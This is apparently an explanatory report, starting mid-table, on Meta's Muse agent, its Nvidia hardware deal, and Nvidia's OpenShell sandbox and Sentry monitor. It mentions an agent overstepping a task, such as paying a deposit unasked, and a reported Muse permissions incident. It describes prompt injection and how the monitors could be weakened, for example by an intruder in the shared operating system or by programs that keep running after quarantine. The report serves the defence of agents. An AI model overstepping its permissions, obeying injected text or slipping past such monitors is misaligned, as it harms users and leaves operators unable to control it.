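| Spectrum-X | Adopted across Meta's infrastructure | Number of switches, network speed per Rubin GPU |
| BlueField-4 | Meta will deploy it | Number of chips, and whether they go in GPU, CPU or storage servers |

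The 2027 date for Vera CPUs comes from the February agreement. The October announcement does not change it, so the CPUs may arrive later than the first Vera Rubin racks.

### What Meta is spending

Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In October, Meta raised the lower end of its full-year forecast, which is now $135 billion to $145 billion. Analysts expected about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 figure.

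These totals cover land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips from every supplier, and Meta doesn't report how much it spends on Muse. But they show why Meta cares about the cost of each token. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investments, was negative $2.1 billion in the quarter. Gerut's report includes a projection that technology infrastructure spending across the industry will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, but it gives no 2027 forecast for Meta.

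### Meta's other chips

For general computing, Meta already has several alternatives to Vera. AMD said in July that Meta had installed millions of its EPYC CPUs and would be a major customer for the next generation, Venice. In April, Meta announced that it would add tens of millions of Graviton cores, which Amazon designs for its own cloud, citing the growth of agents as one reason. About 227,000 Vera CPUs would have 20 million cores. If each virtual CPU used one core, 20 million Graviton cores could run 10 million virtual machines the size of Muse's. The agreement covers all of Meta's work on agents, not just the Muse app.

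Meta's main alternative to Nvidia for running AI models is AMD, whose GPUs it already uses. Meta also designs its own AI chips, called MTIA, with Broadcom. It developed the early versions for systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Meta's published accounts of training Muse describe Nvidia GPUs and contain no evidence that MTIA is used.

### Tuning for Nvidia or keeping Muse portable

Tuning Muse closely for Nvidia hardware can produce large savings. In the Together AI test described earlier, changing one kernel to suit Rubin made that kernel about 1.5 times as fast without any new equipment. The October agreement gives Meta help from Nvidia's engineers, who know the chips best. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, argued in February that buying so much from one company would make Meta's systems easier to design, and that Meta had probably got a good price.

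Mueller also expected the agreement to make Meta's workloads "stickier", meaning harder to move elsewhere. A customer that can't move has less power to resist a price rise. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year beginning around the end of January 2027. Shortages are another risk. Wallstreetcn, which published 龙's article, reported in late September that CPU delivery times had stretched to 25 to 30 weeks as demand from Muse reached the market. A company that can use several makers' chips has more ways around such a delay.

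Which chip is cheapest can also depend on the model. Meta could not benefit from a result like AMD's with Kimi K3 if Muse ran only on Nvidia hardware.

Meta could avoid choosing by tuning Muse separately for each chip, which it is large enough to afford. Suppose serving Muse with untuned software costs $1 billion a year, tuning saves 20%, and a second supplier lowers hardware and running costs by 10%.

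| Approach | Annual cost before extra engineering |
|---|---|
| Portable software, two suppliers | $900 million |
| Tuned for Nvidia only | $800 million |
| Tuned separately for both | $720 million |

Tuning for both chips would be worthwhile if supporting the second cost less than $80 million a year, which is enough to pay more than a hundred engineers. For a company with a $10 million bill, the same percentages would leave only $800,000 for that support, and it would probably do better to choose one supplier. So far, Meta seems to want both. It wrote Muse kernels in the portable language Helion and worked with Nvidia on closer tuning.

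Muse's 16-bit weights can run on any chip with enough memory and suitable software. The NVFP4 weights are harder to move to AMD's GPUs, which use a different 4-bit format, MXFP4, in which 32 weights share each scale instead of 16. Meta would have to compress the model again and check the new version's answers. It would also have to rewrite or retune its most specialized kernels.

Moving users' virtual machines from AMD's CPUs to Vera could also cause compatibility problems, because Vera, like Graviton, uses the Arm instruction set and cannot directly run programs compiled for x86 chips. Meta can install Arm versions of Linux and common tools, but 于 notes that the Muse agent can also compile code and build its own tools. Meta would have to recompile these programs, run them through slower translation software or leave existing users on x86 machines. Starting new users on Vera would avoid most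 of these problems.

Meta would find it hardest to move away from Nvidia if it designed a future Muse model around a feature that only Nvidia provides. For example, it could train a model to work with Rubin's method of dropping half the attention scores. On a chip without that feature, Meta might have to run the model more slowly or retrain it. The way Meta divides the current models' experts across GPUs is less of a concern, because AMD's Helios racks also hold 72 GPUs and could use a similar arrangement.

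## The agent security tools under consideration

Meta and Nvidia have agreed only to consider using OpenShell and Sentry, two Nvidia tools for controlling agents. By early December 2026, neither company had announced that Meta had adopted them. OpenShell limits the files, websites and accounts that an agent can reach. Sentry monitors the agent from a separate chip and can cut it off.

On 1 December, Nvidia named ten organizations that had adopted OpenShell, among them IBM, Palantir and Perplexity. Meta was not on the list, but Nvidia gave the names only as examples, so Meta may be testing or using the tool. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) mentions Meta as one of the model builders whose agents other companies can run on OpenShell. A business could therefore run a Muse-based agent inside OpenShell, whatever Meta chooses for its own app.

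### What can go wrong when an agent has access

Muse can order groceries or call customer service for a user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). It needs access to the user's accounts to do this, and *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reports that it asks for access to email, calendars, shopping accounts and health data. *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the app's privacy disclosures list 31 types of data, the second-highest number among the AI apps compared by the privacy company Surfshark.

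An agent's model receives the user's request, Meta's instructions and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to treat these differently but doesn't guarantee that it will. If a page contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may act on it as though the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can lead a chatbot to give a bad answer, or an agent to send a private file or spend money.

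An agent can also exceed its task without any hostile text. If a user asks Muse to "sort out" a weekend away, the agent may pay a deposit when the user wanted only a list of hotels. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents with wide access to personal data may behave in unexpected ways. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, writes that Meta was investigating a report of this kind in September and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

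### The protections Muse has now

Muse's existing safeguards include a separate virtual machine for each user, the Sentinel agent's checks on outgoing data, and the user's confirmation of messages and payments. The virtual machine holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). This keeps one person's agent away from another person's files. On launch day, Meta published an engineering account of its approach, Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), to help people judge how far they can trust the agent.

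Confirmation lets users catch mistakes that only they would recognize, such as a flight on the wrong weekend. It works less well when the agent asks so often that people approve without reading. An agent that asks at night may also have to wait until morning for an answer.

Sentinel is an agent, so it presumably relies on a model's judgment and can consider context, such as whether a restaurant needs to know about a guest's allergy. But a model may judge two similar cases differently, and each check may make the task more expensive by adding another model call. Sentinel also runs on the same virtual machine as the agent it checks.

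The virtual machine's outer boundary doesn't separate the agent from the user's data. An agent booking a flight doesn't need the user's old tax returns, but they may be on the same machine. OpenShell could add boundaries inside the machine, and Sentry could move some of the checking to separate hardware.

### How OpenShell limits an agent

OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated workspace with limited access to everything outside it. In a September post, NVIDIA (2026) compares the sandbox to a web browser tab, which keeps a harmful page from infecting the rest of the computer. OpenShell likewise treats the agent as untrusted for as long as it runs.

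The operator writes the rules in a policy, a text file that lists what the agent may do. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page describes a system that denies access by default and grants only the permissions that the declared task needs. An October post by NVIDIA (2026) divides the software into four parts:

- the sandbox, which holds the agent and restricts its files and programs;
- the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox and checks each request the agent sends out;
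- the gateway, which starts and stops sandboxes and distributes policies to them;
- the policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy grants more than the operator's limit.

The policy covers four kinds of access, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The operator can change some of the rules while the agent is working.

| Kind of access | What the policy controls | When the operator can change it |
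|---|---|---|
| Files | The folders the agent may read or write | Only when creating the sandbox |
| Programs | Attempts to gain an administrator's powers | Only when creating the sandbox |
| Network | The sites and services the agent may contact | At any time |
| Credentials | The services that may receive a password or access key | At any time |

The kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, enforces the limits on files and programs. These limits still apply when the agent runs code it has written or starts another program. Muse writes its own code for everyday jobs, so limits that covered only Meta's programs would not apply to much of what it does.

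### Booking a trip under a policy

Suppose a user asks the Muse agent to find a free weekend, book a flight to Denver for under $400 and add it to the calendar. An operator using OpenShell might write this policy:

| Resource | Permission for this task |
|---|---|
| Travel folder | Read |
| Calendar | Read; add an event after approval |
| Airline's website | Read; pay after approval |
| Other files, email and other websites | None |

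The gateway starts a sandbox with this policy. When the agent requests free weekends from the calendar service, the supervisor checks the request before it leaves. The policy allows the agent to read the calendar, but the request still needs the user's access key, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder. After checking the destination, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. Because the agent never has the real key, it can't reveal it to another site.

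Next, the agent opens the airline's website and finds a $360 fare. It also finds a link to a hotel site, but the policy doesn't list that site, so the supervisor blocks the connection. The agent can carry on with the flight or ask for more access.

If the operator wants to add the hotel site, the policy prover can check the new permissions against a fixed limit, such as a rule that no travel agent may send email. The prover either proves that the new policy stays within the limit or identifies a specific action that would break it. The operator can then apply the change without restarting the agent.

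A payment counts as a write because the agent has to send information that changes something. For several common types of web traffic, the supervisor can allow reads from a service while blocking writes to it. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, a design for company workspaces, requires a person to approve every action that changes something. A Muse user would probably see much the same question that the app asks now. But if the agent skipped the question, the supervisor would block the payment because the user hadn't given permission.

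The supervisor can't determine whether Denver is the right destination or $360 is a good price. If the agent picks the wrong weekend and the user approves it, the agent has still followed every rule.

This method suits flights because the operator can name the airline in advance, whereas a search for walking boots could lead to thousands of shops. A company can list the few dozen services its staff use. Meta would have to either let the agent read most of the web and restrict only logins, uploads and purchases, or have software write a policy for each task. Nobody could check policies for 10 million people by hand, so the prover might be more useful to Meta than to a typical business.

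The first phase of Nvidia's design for company workspaces gives each user a virtual machine and requires approval for changes. Muse already has much of this. OpenShell belongs to the second phase, inside the workspace, so Meta could add it to the existing machines without rebuilding the service. But OpenShell is still at version 0.1, and an earlier Nvidia post called it an early preview, so Meta would probably test it for some time before relying on it for millions of people.

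### How Sentry watches from outside

OpenShell controls what an agent can access, while Sentry also looks for signs that something has gone wrong. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, the networking and security chip that Meta has said it will deploy. A post by NVIDIA (2026) describes DOCA Tower, a program that reads the agent's network traffic, and DOCA Argus, which inspects the memory of the agent's workspace.

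DOCA Tower is a proxy, so traffic passes through it on the way to its destination. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so Tower ends the encrypted connection, reads the request and checks it against the operator's rules. The rules can depend on both the program that sent the request and the request's destination. For the Denver trip, Sentry could allow a request from the approved browser but block the same request from a program not on the operator's list.

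Argus provides the information about the program by reading the workspace's memory from outside, so the agent doesn't have to report on itself. Sentry can calculate a hash, a short code derived from a program's contents, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. Even a small change to the program produces a different hash.

Sentry can also use AI classifiers to check messages between the agent and its model for behavioral drift, a change from what the agent normally does or was set up to do. If the agent booking the flight started sending its model requests about the user's medical records, a classifier might flag the change even though each request came from an approved program.

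A classifier can run inline, holding each message until it reaches a decision, or out of band, checking a copy while the original goes through. Inline checks can stop a harmful message before it arrives, but they add delay. If each check took 20 milliseconds and the system checked both the request and the reply, a 50-step task would take two seconds longer. Out-of-band checks add no delay, but the system can respond only after the message has gone through. Meta could use inline checks for payments and messages, and out-of-band checks for ordinary browsing.

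When Sentry finds a violation, it can quarantine the agent by blocking its traffic. It also keeps tamper-evident records on BlueField-4, so investigators can trust them even if the main server is compromised.

### Why the tools run on different processors

In September, Nvidia described its Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that combines OpenShell and Sentry and that other companies can follow or adapt. The OpenShell Reference Architecture, announced on 21 October, extends the design to the machines that run the models. Gibson reports that Jensen Huang summed it up by saying that "agents can think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField".

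| Processor | Its job in the reference architecture | Its part in the Denver trip |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Runs the model | Chooses the next step |
| Vera CPU | Runs the agent's programs and OpenShell | Opens the airline's site and checks the policy |
| BlueField-4 | Runs Sentry | Inspects traffic and can cut the agent off |

OpenShell's supervisor runs outside the sandbox but shares a processor and operating system with the agent. An intruder who took control of that operating system could interfere with the supervisor, but that control would not by itself let them interfere with Sentry, which runs on BlueField-4.

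BlueField-4 also sits on the only path between the agent and its model. The agent needs the model to choose each new step, so cutting this path stops it from planning further. A program that the agent has already started could keep running on the Vera CPU until OpenShell or the operator stopped it. The design therefore needs controls on both BlueField-4 and the Vera CPU.

The September post also proposes giving agents more authority as operators become able to see more of the agents' reasoning. AI labs, the companies that use agents, and hardware makers would share responsibility. With Muse, Meta is both the lab and the company running the agent. If Meta adopted the design, Nvidia would supply the hardware and tools, but Meta would write nearly all the rules and decide how to respond to alarms.

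*NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the whole design as intended for businesses. Meta could adopt only part of it. OpenShell can run on ordinary Linux servers, including the AMD machines that host Muse now, but Sentry would need BlueField-4 in those servers.

### How strong the evidence is

Nvidia has explained in some detail how the tools work, but there is much less evidence that they are effective. By early December 2026, no independent safety test of OpenShell or Sentry had appeared, nor had any error rate for Sentry's classifiers. Nvidia, which sells the hardware, is the only source for most of its claims about the tools.

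Nvidia's best-known claim is that Sentry stops an agent "in milliseconds". The claim appears in the October announcement, developer posts and Nvidia's product page, but no test supporting it has surfaced. The figure is also harder to judge because Nvidia doesn't specify what starting point it measures from. A chip can plausibly block traffic within milliseconds of receiving an order, but recognizing that an agent is doing something harmful could take far longer.

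An out-of-band check can be too slow even if it takes only a few milliseconds. At one gigabit per second, a machine can send about 600 kilobytes in five milliseconds, and a home address or card number takes up less than 100 bytes. Fast quarantine would still limit a large leak, but only an inline check could keep a short private message from leaving.

NVIDIA also says that its security software detects threats up to 1,000 times as fast as "software-only agentless approaches", which scan a machine without installing a program on it. The "agent" in "agentless" is that program, not an AI agent. At the maximum speedup, a threat that took the slower scanner a minute to detect would take 60 milliseconds.

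False alarms could be a bigger problem for Muse than slow reactions. The table is based on assumptions of 2.5 million daily users, 100 model calls per user per day, one harmful call in a million, and a classifier that catches 95% of harmful calls.

| Harmless calls wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Alarms that are genuine | Users with a false alarm each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 million | 1 in 10,500 | 63% |
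| 0.1% | 250,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 1 in 106 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 250 | About half | 0.01% |

A classifier that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless calls would still interrupt one user in ten every day. If Sentry quarantined the agent each time, it would leave people's bookings half finished. Meta would probably reserve automatic quarantine for clear violations, such as a program with the wrong hash, and send uncertain cases to a second check. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how many cases would be uncertain.

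OpenShell's fixed rules avoid this kind of guesswork because the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. A proof from the prover is also stronger evidence than a test on examples because it covers every action in the prover's model of the permissions. But the proof doesn't show that the software enforces those permissions correctly or that the operator chose sensible limits.

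NVIDIA reports that CoreWeave found sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading x86 CPU, and agents finished their cycles of model and tool calls 1.8 times as fast. One rack supported more than 11,000 agent workspaces at once. At that density, Meta would need about 230 racks to run a workspace for each of the 2.5 million daily users at once, although Muse's machines may need more memory or processing power than those in the test.

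Nvidia also says running Sentry on BlueField-4 increases the number of agents a system can hold by up to 20%. The figure is plausible if security work would otherwise take a sixth of the CPU's time, because freeing that time leaves room for 20% more agents. For Meta, this could offset part of the cost of the extra chip.

### What monitoring would mean for privacy

Sentry may have to read a message to detect that it was misdirected. The amount of personal information it processes depends on which functions an operator uses.

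| Function | What it examines | Likely personal content |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for requests | Decrypted traffic | Destinations, searches, form entries |
| Memory inspection | The agent's running workspace | Whatever the agent has open |
| Classifiers | Text exchanged with the model | Emails, plans, health questions |
| Security records | Past activity and decisions | A history of the user's errands |

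Meta already processes this information to run Muse, so Sentry wouldn't necessarily expose anything that Meta's systems can't read today. It could still create more copies, keep them longer and make them available to security staff. Sentry can also pass its records to other security products, widening access further. Records that nobody can secretly alter help an investigation but may make it harder to fulfill a user's request to delete everything.

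Monitoring would also affect people who have never used Muse and so can't consent through the app's settings. If a friend emails a user about an illness, both the agent and the monitoring system may read the message. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a similar concern about what the agent remembers, noting that Meta's services have 3.9 billion users whose information could reach it through friends, family and other contacts.

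Meta could reduce the exposure by recording only the time, destination and decision for routine requests and keeping the text only when a check flags one. Fixed rules need less content than classifiers, so Meta could protect privacy better by using classifiers only for risky actions. Neither company has described what Sentry would collect from Muse or how long Meta would keep it.

### Confidential computing on WhatsApp and in Muse

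In February, Meta said it had adopted Nvidia Confidential Computing for private messaging on WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can read them. An AI feature that processes a chat in a data center needs readable text, which the server's operator would normally be able to see.

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a server has to decrypt the data in memory before working on it. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected workspace with a key that the rest of the server can't obtain, so the data is readable only inside the chip. For AI, the same protection has to cover the GPU and its connection to the CPU.

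The user's device also has to check what software is running in the workspace. The chip produces a signed report that includes a hash of that software, a step called attestation. The device compares the hash with the expected value and sends the data only if they match. If Meta changed the software to save a copy of the messages, the hash would change and the device could withhold the data. Attestation doesn't show whether the approved software itself protects the data, so outsiders need a way to inspect that software.

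The February arrangement does not automatically protect tasks that people send to Muse through WhatsApp. Muse receives those messages and has to read them. It also keeps files and memories between tasks, while a feature that summarizes a chat can delete everything when it finishes. To give Muse similar protection, Meta would have to extend it to the virtual machine, its storage and the GPUs that run the model. Websites would still receive whatever the agent typed into them.

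According to Chen, Muse launched without Confidential VM, a feature Meta intended to add later in 2026. If Confidential VM encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the rest of the server can't read it, Sentry could not inspect that memory from outside in the usual way. Meta could instead run the checks inside the protected machine and use attestation to let users' devices verify which checks are running. But the checks would then be less independent than they are on a separate processor.
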